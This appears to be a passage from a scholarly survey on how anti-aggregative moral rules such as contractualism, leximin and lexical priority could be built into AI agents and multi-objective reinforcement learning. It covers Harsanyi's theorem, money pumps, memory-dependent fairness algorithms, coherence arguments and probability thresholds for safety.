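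For software, this would make the source of randomness morally important. An ordinary random-number generator computes its results from a starting value, so once that value is set, what happens to the victim is already determined. With a quantum device, it might not be. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

### Fried's dilemma

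The law professor Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that neither judging by prospects nor judging by outcomes gives contractualists a workable alternative to aggregation. If people judge a principle by their prospects, and those prospects are broadly similar, each will want the principle that maximizes her own expected welfare. That is roughly the principle that maximizes total welfare, so contractualists reach the same answer as aggregation. If people judge by how they will actually fare, anyone an activity would kill can veto it, and this blocks almost any useful activity. The philosopher John Broome called this "moral gridlock".

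Many contractualists try to avoid this by judging harms ex post when they are certain to occur and ex ante when they are not. Scanlon would interrupt the football match to rescue Jones, but he would allow new transmission towers to be built, even though building them will probably injure some workers just as badly. Fried replies that no harm is certain, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. She adds that how certain a harm seems depends on how we describe it. If a vaccine kills one in a million recipients and ten million people receive it, we can describe the harm as a tiny risk to each person or as about ten deaths.

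The first half of Fried's dilemma applies well to the hostages and the anonymous records, but less well when people's prospects differ sharply. In the million-person case, an ex ante agent lets about 1,000 people die to save one, so its rule is certainly not equivalent to aggregation there. Fried grants that such exceptions exist but thinks they are uncommon, and she expects contractualists to abandon the rule when following it does too much harm.

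Gridlock also requires an alternative that leaves nobody very badly off, and an agent responsible for many people rarely has one. If somebody will die whatever the agent does, and every death counts as 0, an ex post leximin agent minimizes the number of deaths before it considers anything else. Francis cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. An agent that planned a hundred million trips would expect about ten deaths, and it would cancel every trip made only for pleasure.

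### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that two attractive requirements together commit an agent to ranking gambles by a sum of people's utilities. As Rüger (2020) presents the theorem in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, the first requirement is that each person's preferences among gambles, and the agent's, obey expected utility theory. The second is ex ante Pareto. In the form the proof needs, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and must prefer one if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

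The proof is short in outline. By ex ante Pareto, the agent's score W for a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. Let a and b be the lists of everyone's utilities in two outcomes, and suppose a fair coin decides between them. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between her levels in a and b. Under expected utility theory, the agent's score for the coin toss must also be halfway between its scores for the two outcomes:

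W(½a + ½b) = ½W(a) + ½W(b).

The same holds for every other probability, so W must be linear. Apart from a constant, it is a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

and if the agent treats everyone alike, the weights are equal. Any rule that refuses to add people up must therefore reject at least one premise, and lotteries for scarce goods show which.

Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only dose of a drug. Whoever gets it will have a welfare level of 100, and the other will have 0. If the agent gives it to Ana, their expected welfare levels are (100, 0), and if it tosses a coin, they are (50, 50). Leximin applied to expected welfare ranks the coin toss higher. But anonymity implies that the two possible results, (100, 0) and (0, 100), are equally good, and under expected utility theory a gamble between equally good results is as good as either one.

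The economist Peter Diamond defended the coin toss in 1967 because it gives both people a fair chance, though one of them still ends up with nothing. Leximin applied to outcomes is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing who gets the dose, so an agent following it could give the dose to Ana every time. An agent that prefers the toss may prefer to toss again once the coin has landed.

Suppose the agent could also treat both patients with a weaker drug that would leave each at 40. Leximin on expected welfare still favours the coin toss, because (50, 50) is better than (40, 40), while leximin on outcomes favours the weaker drug. This is a version of a case from the economist Roger Myerson, in which concern for the final distribution conflicts with ex ante Pareto. With a hundred patients and one dose, each patient's expected level in a fair lottery is 1. An ex ante agent would hold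 the lottery instead of giving everyone a drug that leaves them at 0.9, even though 99 patients would end up at 0.

| Rule | Ex ante Pareto | Expected utility theory for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Accepts | Accepts |
| Leximin on expected welfare | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expected level of whoever ends up worst off | Rejects | Accepts |
| Expected lowest level, then expected second-lowest, and so on | Rejects | Accepts all but continuity |
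| Pairwise claims and ARC, ex ante | Accepts when there are two options | Rejects, because its preferences can cycle |
| Pairwise claims and ARC, ex post | Rejects | Rejects |

Rüger concludes that people who object to aggregation should be egalitarians, because concern for equality is their best reason to reject a premise. Concern for equal chances is a reason to reject expected utility theory for the agent, and concern for equal results is a reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

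### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Engineers face this choice when a learning agent has several objectives. They can give it a list of rewards, one for each person, and a function f that turns the list into a single score. If R is the list of total rewards from one run of the task, they can have the agent maximize either

f(E[R]) or E[f(R)].

Researchers call the first criterion *scalarized expected returns* and the second *expected scalarized returns*. The first applies f to people's prospects, and the second applies it to what people receive. If f is a weighted sum, the two are equal. If f is the minimum, they can differ, and the first is never lower than the second. For Ana and Ben, the coin toss scores 50 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, while the weaker drug scores 40 on both.

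The choice between judging by prospects and judging by outcomes depends partly on whether the same people go through the task many times. If an agent tosses a coin each week to decide which of two workers gets the better shift, each will get close to half of the better shifts over several years, so their expected shares are a good guide to what they receive. Results don't average out this way for patients who each need one transplant. An engineer who ran a simulation thousands of times, averaged each patient's results and reported the lowest average would be measuring prospects, and could miss that someone dies in every run.

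The second criterion is also harder to optimize. Many standard algorithms assume that an agent can add up rewards step by step without remembering what it has already collected. With the minimum, the value of another unit for Ana depends on how much she and Ben have received so far, so the agent must track both totals.

### Extinction risk

Human extinction is an extreme example of a shared risk, because everyone alive would die together. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation. But each person's ex ante claim is only 0.0001, so an ex ante agent would spend the money on saving one identified person instead. Assigning ex post claims to ranks gives the same result, because the chance that anybody in any rank benefits is still one in a million. The agent would still fund the project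 if nobody had a stronger competing claim, so it isn't ignoring small probabilities.

*Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) develops this into an objection to strong longtermism, the view that in many decisions we should do whatever is best for the very long-run future. In its example, a donor can give a million dollars either to GiveDirectly, where it would substantially help about a thousand poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where it would have a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people.

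Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that restrict aggregation would favour GiveDirectly. He adds that coming into existence may benefit someone less than escaping extreme poverty, which would further weaken future people's claims. He therefore advises longtermists to argue against such views instead of trying to accommodate them. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) similarly concludes that strict non-aggregation favours focusing on the near and medium term.

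Others argue that contractualists should fund malaria nets before work on extinction risk. Critics reply that an ex ante contractualist wouldn't fund the nets either. Each net only slightly reduces its user's risk of death, so an ex ante contractualist should prefer to spend a billion dollars curing one named patient of a rare disease. Defenders can answer that a risk of death, however small, is always relevant to another person's death, but this answer gives up the ex ante test that ranked work on extinction risk below the nets.

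Francis gives an argument for that change. Suppose the agent should help the million when their risks are independent and about 1,000 will die. Each person's risk must then be relevant to the identified person's death. If relevance depends only on comparing individuals, it can't matter whether the others would die at the same time, so the risk remains relevant when all million would live or die together. In his example, the agent should remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death from eight million New Yorkers instead of saving a hundred Texans from certain death.

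The argument supports spending to guard against unlikely pandemics and nuclear war, and against extinction to the extent that it threatens people who are already alive. It doesn't determine how much weight to give people who would never exist if humanity went extinct, because they don't face a risk of death.

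## Decisions over time and whether an agent would keep its rule

An agent that acts for months or years learns things between its decisions. If it judges claims ex ante, it may drop a plan once it learns who will be harmed. If its preferences are cyclic, it may accept a series of trades that hurts someone and benefits nobody it serves. If it maximizes the lowest total welfare, it can choose badly unless it remembers whom it has already helped.

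### Plans that change when the agent learns names

In the hostage case, an ex ante agent that can't see into the boxes lets the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box, because this raises each hostage's expected welfare by 0.1. If the agent can look inside before the villain fires and sees Zeta in the ordinary box, it protects her instead. It would do the same for anyone it found there, so it can predict this change of plan before looking. It would even make every hostage 0.09 worse off to avoid looking.

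Strack and Taubinsky trace the study of such reversals to the economist Robert Strotz, who asked in 1955 whether a planner who is free to reconsider a plan will "abide by it or disobey it". Changing a plan after learning something isn't always inconsistent. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* shows that, for preferences with a single peak, a change of ranking reveals inconsistency only if the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. The ex ante agent's reversal meets this condition because it happens whoever is in the box.

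Leximin on expected welfare can also waste a good outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben need the same dose of a drug, which is worth 100 at first and loses 1 unit each time the agent tosses a coin. Ana wins the first toss. Giving her the dose now would produce (99, 0), while another toss would give each an expected 49, so the agent tosses again. If it always expects the next toss to be the last, it stops only when the dose is worth 1 unit.

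Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connects this kind of reversal to whether a rule sums welfare. Suppose rain is equally likely to fall on Ana's farm or Ben's, and the agent has one load of fertilizer to divide between them. The full load is worth 30 to the farmer who gets the rain and 10 to the other. Before the rain, leximin on expected welfare favours giving the whole load to the farmer who gets the rain, so each expects 15. Once it rains on Ana's farm, the same rule favours giving her a quarter of the load and Ben the rest, so each gets 7.5.

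An agent that maximizes the sum gives the whole load to the farmer with rain whether it decides early or late. Myerson proves that a rule must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal, meaning that it never wastes welfare, and satisfies a linearity condition, which roughly means that the time of the decision makes no difference. A weaker condition, concavity, roughly requires that nobody lose when the agent decides early. Together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, concavity allows either a utilitarian rule or an egalitarian one.

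People also reverse their choices. In an experiment described in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, participants most often chose the option that gave everyone fair prospects, then switched to the one with a fair result when they could choose again after learning more. The researchers also examined how participants planned for contingencies and whether they wanted to bind themselves. They concluded that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying a simple rule of fairness at each point. An agent with this preference wouldn't regret its choices, but both farmers would still get half of what they could have expected.

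### A money pump, step by step

Take ARC's cycle among a dying person, ten people facing severe impairments and a hundred facing mild ones. Suppose an agent is on its way to treat the hundred, and a dispatcher offers it three trades.

1. The agent can go to the dying person instead. It accepts, because mild impairments are irrelevant to a death.
2. It can leave the dying person and go to the ten. It accepts, by 400 to 100.
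3. The dying person is now out of reach, and the agent can return to the hundred if it gives the dispatcher one dose of their medicine. It accepts, by 1,485 to 400.

The agent is back where it started, except that it can treat only 99 people instead of 100, and neither the dying person nor any of the ten has gained. If the dispatcher repeats the offers, the agent keeps accepting until it can treat only 27, because 27 mild impairments still outweigh the ten severe ones by 405 to 400. By then the dispatcher has 73 doses.

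The pump works only if the dispatcher can put the dying person out of reach for the third trade and bring her back for the next round. An agent that expected her to return could treat her claim as still competing in the third trade, so the mild impairments would stay irrelevant and the agent would go to the ten. The pump therefore exploits an agent that treats each menu as complete, as a program that handles requests one at a time would.

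### Remembering whom the agent has helped

A maximin agent needs memory even when its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose it gives one unit of welfare to Ana or Ben at each of two steps, and maximizes the lower of their totals. The lower total is 0 if Ana gets both units and 1 if each person gets one. The right choice at the second step therefore depends on who received the first unit, even if everything else is the same.

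An agent with a clock could follow a fixed schedule, giving the first unit to Ana and the second to Ben. But if chance decides who gets the first unit, a clock isn't enough. An agent that doesn't remember who got it achieves an expected minimum of 0.5 whatever it does at the second step, while one that remembers always achieves 1. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members have different tastes, and needs to know who got their favourite in previous weeks.

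This undermines Bellman's method, the standard way to plan in reinforcement learning. The method works backwards, giving each situation a value equal to the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. It assumes that the best way to continue doesn't depend on what people have already received. This is true when the objective is a sum of rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to the total whichever continuation the agent chooses.

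If an agent maximizes the minimum, its best continuation can depend on what people have already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which one continuation gives two people (1, 1) and another gives them (10, 0). Taken alone, the first has the higher minimum. But if the two people have already received (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second has a much higher minimum.

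Peng and colleagues repair the method by including everyone's accumulated rewards in the description of the situation. Let s be the state of the environment, r the list of totals so far, t the number of steps left and W the welfare function, such as the minimum. Without discounting, the recursion is

V(s, r, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, r + R(s, a), t − 1),

where a is an action, R(s, a) lists the reward it gives each person, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. When no steps are left, V(s, r, 0) = W(r). In the two-step example, if Ana has received the first unit, the agent compares W(2, 0) = 0 with W(1, 1) = 1 and gives the second unit to Ben.

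The cost is the number of possible totals. If two people can each have any whole total from 0 to 100, there are about 10,000 combinations, and with five people there are about ten billion. The algorithm, called Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds totals down to multiples of a chosen step α. Its running time grows in proportion to

|S|² |A| (T/α)ᵈ,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, T the number of steps and d the number of people. This avoids enumerating every possible history, but it is still exponential in the number of people.

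Peng and colleagues prove that if W is uniformly continuous and α is small enough, RAVI finds a policy as close to the best one as the designer likes. The minimum is uniformly continuous, since changing everyone's total slightly changes the lowest total only slightly. Leximin's tie-breaks are not, so the guarantee covers maximin but not leximin.

They tested RAVI on a simulated taxi that had 100 steps to serve several queues of passengers in a 15-by-15 grid. The table gives the average reward of the worst-served queue. The two switching methods follow the best policy for one queue for a fixed time, then do the same for the next queue. Welfare Q-learning is Fan and colleagues' algorithm.

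| Queues | RAVI | Switching, learned policies | Switching, computed policies | Welfare Q-learning | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 4.07 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.66 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues report that RAVI generally beats the alternatives, but on the minimum it does so only with four or five queues. With two, simply switching between queues did better, so RAVI was missing good policies. They used α = 1, which is coarser than the guarantee allows. The result for the weighted sum is clearer, since it left at least one queue with nothing every time.

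### How much an agent can afford to remember

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Remembering to Be Fair* when a finite memory is enough to track how everyone is doing. The measure of people's situations must take only finitely many values, and a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) must be able to compute the current value from the history. Totals that can grow forever don't meet these conditions, but an agent that runs for a limited time can still store them.

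Final totals can hide unfairness along the way. Suppose one plan sends 20,000 vaccine doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B, while another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends with 40,000 doses under both plans, so maximin on final totals is indifferent. But if the agent checks the lower running total every month, it finds 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000 under the first plan and 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 under the second.

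Long memories can also make learning harder. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained agents to share two resources per step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently benefited more than the others. An agent that remembered exact totals of past benefits learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. Agents that gradually discounted past benefits still learned. Every agent had a million training steps, enough for only 100 runs of 10,000 steps, so the experiment shows that exact memory made learning difficult but doesn't show that it made fairness impossible.

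Discounting the past has a moral drawback, though. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps and more than 99 per cent after 500. Someone the agent neglected long ago would then look no worse off than anyone else.

In some settings, the agent doesn't need a memory. Matsui's *Reinforcement Learning Considering Worst Case and Equality within Episodes* keeps each step's reward as a separate entry in the vector instead of adding it to someone's total. Adding the same entry to two vectors never changes their leximin ranking. For example, (3, 4) beats (2, 5), so (1, 3, 4) beats (1, 2, 5). The backward method therefore works for an agent that treats each patient only once, as long as its actions have predictable results. When they don't, averaging the vectors can lead to bad choices under leximin.

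*Algorithms for Leximin-Optimal Fair Policies in Repeated Games* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008) considers an agent that faces the same choice forever and cares only about people's average rewards. The agent can use a fixed lottery because the order of its actions doesn't affect those averages. If its options give two people rewards of (100, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 100), applying leximin separately in each round gives each person 1 unit per round. Choosing the first option half the time and the last option the other half gives each person an average of 50.

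### Staying consistent, and what it costs

An agent makes a *resolute choice* if it carries out a plan it has adopted even when its rule, applied again, would favour something else. A resolute agent gives Ana the whole load of fertilizer, and both farmers get the prospects that made the plan attractive. But it must also let the villain kill Zeta, even after the agent sees that she is in the ordinary box. It can tell her that she had the same chance as everyone else, though she no longer does. The agent must also distinguish information that its plan already allowed for from surprises that justify a new plan.

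Under *sophisticated planning*, the agent instead predicts its later choices and picks the best course of action that it will actually follow. It knows that it will divide the fertilizer once the rain falls, so it would give something up to have someone make the plan binding. If nobody can, each farmer gets 7.5.

This foresight protects the agent from the dispatcher's first round of trades, if the agent knows that there will be only three. The agent sees that going to the ten would lead it back to the 99, so it stays with the dying person. But the dispatcher can still exploit it with another sequence of offers. Suppose the agent can treat 99 mild impairments now or wait. If it waits, it can help the ten or wait again, and if it waits again, it can treat all hundred mild impairments or save the dying person. It predicts that it would save the dying person at the last stage, and would therefore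 help the ten at the stage before, because their claims outweigh hers. So it treats the 99 now, since their claims outweigh those of the ten by 1,485 to 400, although it could have treated all hundred by waiting twice.

The agent can also *rank whole policies once, at the start*, and follow the best one. This requires it to anticipate everything it might learn. The result also depends on when it ranks them. If it does so before it can tell people apart, leximin on expected welfare turns into a sum, as it did with the anonymous records, and the agent follows the policy with the highest sum for as long as the plan lasts. This doesn't happen if it ranks policies by the expected level of whoever ends up worst off. Its later choices will also agree with its plan, provided that it remembers everyone's totals, but tracking them takes extra work.

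### Would the agent rewrite its own rule?

A decision rule is *reflectively stable* if an agent that follows it would keep it when given the chance to replace it. The agent judges a replacement by its current rule. An agent that maximizes the expected value of the lowest individual total therefore has no reason to switch to maximizing the sum of those totals, since its current rule already selects the best policy by that standard. It might still switch if the new rule took less computation, or if people treated it better for having that rule.

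An ex ante leximin agent does have a reason to change its rule. Before the rain falls, it expects its future self to halve both farmers' prospects, so it would like to prevent this, and it could do so by adopting a weighted sum. If the agent can choose at random between policies, the combinations of expected welfare it can achieve form a convex set. By a standard theorem, any Pareto-efficient policy then maximizes some weighted sum of people's expected welfare, although some of the weights may be zero. In the farmers' case the weights are equal, and an agent that adopted this sum would give the whole load to whoever got the rain.

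But those weights suit only the choices the agent foresaw. If it later faced an unexpected choice between sparing Ana a loss of 10 units and giving 1 unit each to eleven neighbours, a sum that weights everyone equally would favour the neighbours. The agent could avoid this by keeping leximin and adding an instruction to carry out the fertilizer plan.

### The coherence argument and its critics

Some AI researchers expect capable agents to abandon any rule that conflicts with expected utility theory. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

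1. An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence acts as though it maximized the expectation of a single utility function.
2. An agent that violates one of these axioms is liable to choose a course of action that is worse by its own standards than another it could have taken.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid such losses.
4. They will therefore act as expected utility maximizers.

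The first step is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives as the classical example of a "coherence theorem". The remaining steps are not theorems. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions that may well be false. He also distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom from the prediction that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

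His main example is completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them. Suppose an agent neither has a preference between A and B nor is indifferent between them, but prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−. It might trade A for B and then B for A−. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), report that Petersen has formalized a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that violating completeness may lead an agent to a dominated strategy but doesn't have to.

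An agent that always refuses A− after giving up A behaves much like one that prefers B to A−, so it is debatable whether its preferences are still incomplete. ARC's problem is that its preferences are cyclic, not that they are incomplete, but a similar precaution would still stop the dispatcher. After giving up the chance to treat all of the hundred, it could refuse to treat only 99 of them and go to the ten instead. It would have to remember what it had given up, but it wouldn't have to add up every claim.

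Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that full coherence is too demanding. They cite Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, for the view that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. *Math for AI safety* makes the related criticism that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. An agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit it might do better to accept an occasional loss than to check all of its preferences for consistency.

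Their other objection is that coherence alone is little help in predicting what an agent will do. Even an agent that does nothing counts as maximizing some utility function. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out, expected utility can describe any behaviour if utility may depend on the whole history of actions. If we assign 1 to every history in which an agent obeys ARC and 0 to the rest, the agent counts as an expected utility maximizer without changing any of its choices. The prediction has content only if we restrict what utility can depend on, for instance to people's final welfare.

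*Absolutist AI* considers whether pressure to be coherent would make an advanced agent drop absolute constraints. It answers that coherence arguments assume the agent is trained on a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, which isn't true of the training it proposes. This leaves open whether the constraints would survive if someone later retrained the agent on such a reward.

Even if the coherence argument succeeds, it doesn't require an agent to maximize a sum over people. An agent that maximizes the expected level of whoever ends up worst off satisfies all four axioms, and Harsanyi's theorem yields a sum only for agents that also accept ex ante Pareto. Both farmers would ask this agent to promise the whole load to whoever gets the rain, but it would refuse because one of them would end up with nothing. The refusal halves what each farmer can expect, but no trader can use it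 to run a money pump on the agent.

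## Lexicographic thresholds and small probabilities

Engineers who want an agent to be safe often rank its objectives instead of the people it affects. For example, avoiding deaths might come first and delivering parcels quickly second. One objective has *strict lexical priority* over another if the agent compares options by the first and uses the second only to break ties. If J₁ and J₂ measure how well an option does on the first and second objectives, option x is better than option y when J₁(x) > J₁(y), or when J₁(x) = J₁(y) and J₂(x) > J₂(y).

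A lexicographic threshold replaces the first objective, J₁(x), with min(J₁(x), c), where c is the level the agent must secure. Options at or above c tie on the first objective, so the second decides between them. Below c, the first objective still has strict priority.

Leximin, by contrast, ignores which score measures which goal. Suppose two plans score (6, 2) and (5, 90) for safety and speed. Strict priority selects (6, 2) because it is safer. With a safety threshold of 5, both plans are safe enough, so the agent selects the faster one, (5, 90). Leximin also selects (5, 90), but only because that plan's lowest score is 5 and the other's is 2. It would make the same choice if the first plan scored 2 for safety and 6 for speed.

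In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith credits Rawls with the term "lexical priority". In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls puts basic liberties before equality of opportunity, and equality of opportunity before the difference principle. He saw that later principles could apply only if the earlier ones set limited requirements that a society could fully meet, and he supposed that equal liberty was such a requirement.

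Sufficiency thresholds apply the idea to welfare. Under such a rule, everyone should first have enough, and gains above that level matter only afterwards. The rule still needs a way to combine shortfalls below the threshold. If it adds them and the threshold is 50, then 51 people at level 49 have a combined shortfall of 51, which outweighs the shortfall of 50 for one person at level 0.

### When one chance in ten million decides

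Suppose a delivery agent gives strict priority to avoiding deaths. One plan delivers 1,000 parcels with a three-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash, and another delivers a single parcel with a two-in-ten-million chance. The agent chooses the second. Two real plans almost never carry equal risk, so the number of parcels almost never affects its choice. If leaving the van in the depot is safest, the agent delivers nothing.

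Giving death an infinite disutility creates a different problem. In Martin Smith's example, a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, whose chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the three medicines have the same expected value, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Comparing the chances of death first and everything else afterwards correctly picks the safest medicine, but it also keeps the van in the depot, because driving it adds a small chance of death.

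### Limits on the risk of each act

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that someone who accepts lexical priority has three options. They can hold that any chance of violating the higher requirement rules out an act, but then almost every act is wrong. They can hold that only a certain violation rules it out, but then the requirement almost never applies. Or they can set a probability cut-off, above which no benefit can justify the act and below which a large enough benefit can.

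But risks accumulate when the cut-off applies to each act separately. If n independent acts each have a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent with a 1 per cent limit on the risk of harm from each act may perform a hundred acts that each carry a 0.9 per cent risk. The chance of at least one harm is then 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60 per cent.

Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose that killing him is absolutely wrong if he isn't, and that we may not act when the probability of wrongful killing is above a threshold. With two such skiers, that probability may be just under the threshold for each shot but over it for the pair.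 The rule then permits each shooting, whether or not we shoot the other skier, but forbids shooting both.

One could apply the limit to whole sequences of acts instead. Huemer replies that this would shut down the courts. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. If the chance is just under that in each of a million trials, the courts will almost certainly convict at least one innocent person.

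He also asks whose acts belong to the sequence. If each juror counts only his own acts, a juror who sat on an earlier doubtful case needs stronger proof than a fellow juror who did not. A designer would have to decide whether copies of an agent share one risk allowance. If each copy has its own, the agent can stay within the limit by dividing a dangerous job among a thousand copies.

Huemer prefers to give the higher requirement a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability. If a death counts as much as ten million headaches, each act with a 0.9 per cent risk counts as 90,000 headaches, and a hundred of them count as nine million. This solves the accumulation problem, but it also means that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

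### Limits on the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the cut-off in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. Shooting one skier does not increase the other's risk of wrongful death, so shooting both is permissible if shooting each alone is. On this view, the agent may perform its hundred acts if each endangers a different person.

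But if all hundred acts endanger the same person, her risk reaches 60 per cent. Huemer points out that the original conflict then returns, because each act is permissible but the combination isn't. An agent would have to track the risk it has imposed on each person.

In Huemer's other objection, a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 per cent chance that they are all non-combatants. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. A limit of 10 per cent per person forbids the first option but allows the other two. If only the first and third are available, the soldier must destroy a city. Like the ex ante claims discussed earlier, this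 limit gives too little protection to victims whom chance selects from a large group.

### Putting a ceiling on small harms

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics with ordinary expected utility theory. On their approach, as Martin Smith explains it, each additional headache adds less disutility than the one before, and the total never reaches a fixed limit. In his illustration, one headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾, and a death as −2, so no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

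With these figures, though, two headaches outweigh a 50 per cent risk of death, which has an expected disutility of only 1. If a death counts as −200 instead, no number of headaches outweighs a risk of 1 per cent or more. The ratio of the ceiling to the disutility of death is therefore a probability cut-off. Below it, some finite number of headaches always outweighs the risk of death. For example, four headaches outweigh a 0.9 per cent risk.

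This cut-off doesn't let risks accumulate if the agent evaluates its hundred acts as one plan. Preventing the headaches then adds at most 2 to the plan's value, while the expected deaths subtract 180. The drawback, as Martin Smith notes, is that the method gives some people's wellbeing less weight than others'. In his illustration, the tenth person's headache counts for 1/512 as much as the first person's, although the two are equally painful.

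Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) offers another solution. It gives each kind of value its own scale, so that deaths and headaches are never measured in the same unit, and lets the agent ignore sufficiently small risks. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that the results of ignoring small probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an agent ignores anything less likely than 0.1 per cent, and its plan has a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. The agent takes this risk into account if it lists "someone dies" as one possibility, but ignores it entirely if it lists twenty separate causes of death at 0.05 per cent each.

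Martin Smith would instead ignore possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. If a part routinely fails once in ten million uses, a fatal failure is improbable but not abnormal, so it would presumably still count. His *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to three objections that Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raised against this proposal.

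### Why a prohibition is hard to add on

These difficulties also affect the plan of giving an AI any moral theory and adding an absolute ban on causing serious harm. D'Alessandro argues that a probability cut-off gives an agent no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts. If the agent must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, both options exceed the cut-off.

A lexicographic threshold helps somewhat, because the agent still compares options that fall below the required level of safety. But if safety means the probability that nobody dies, a thousand certain deaths and certain extinction both score 0. The agent then chooses between them using the next objective, so it might choose extinction if that option has faster deliveries. Measuring safety by the expected number of deaths avoids this, because it adds up deaths within the first objective.

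D'Alessandro quotes Barrington's five requirements for an adequate theory. Such a theory should forbid acts that are sufficiently likely to violate a duty, allow good consequences to justify small enough risks, minimize the severity of violations, remain sensitive to small probabilities, and put higher duties before lower considerations. D'Alessandro reports that no theory has yet gained wide acceptance.

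### Teaching an agent to put safety first

Most planning software for self-driving cars doesn't rank objectives. The standard method gives weights to safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and minimizes the weighted total (Wang, 2025, *AI Agents and Hard Choices*). Lexicographic reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps a separate estimate for each objective.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) generalized a 1998 algorithm of this kind. For each objective i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. It then chooses an action as follows.

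1. Find the highest Q₁ and keep every action within a tolerance τ of it.
2. Among those, find the highest Q₂ and keep every action within τ of that.
3. Continue through the remaining objectives, then choose at random among the actions left.

Suppose an agent puts safety before progress. Braking has a safety value of −0.50 and a progress value of 1, slowing down has values of −0.51 and 9, and speeding up has values of −2 and 20. The agent slows down if the tolerance τ is 0.05 and brakes if there is no tolerance.

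This tolerance, or *slack*, is necessary because the agent learns from noisy experience. Its estimates for two equally safe actions will nearly always differ slightly, so without slack it would choose between them based on noise and never consider progress. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, τ is above 0 but smaller than the smallest true difference in value between any two actions. A designer generally can't know that difference in advance.

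For larger values of τ, they prove that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100τ. Concessions that are negligible at each step can therefore add up, just as small risks can add up when a rule limits only the risk of each act.

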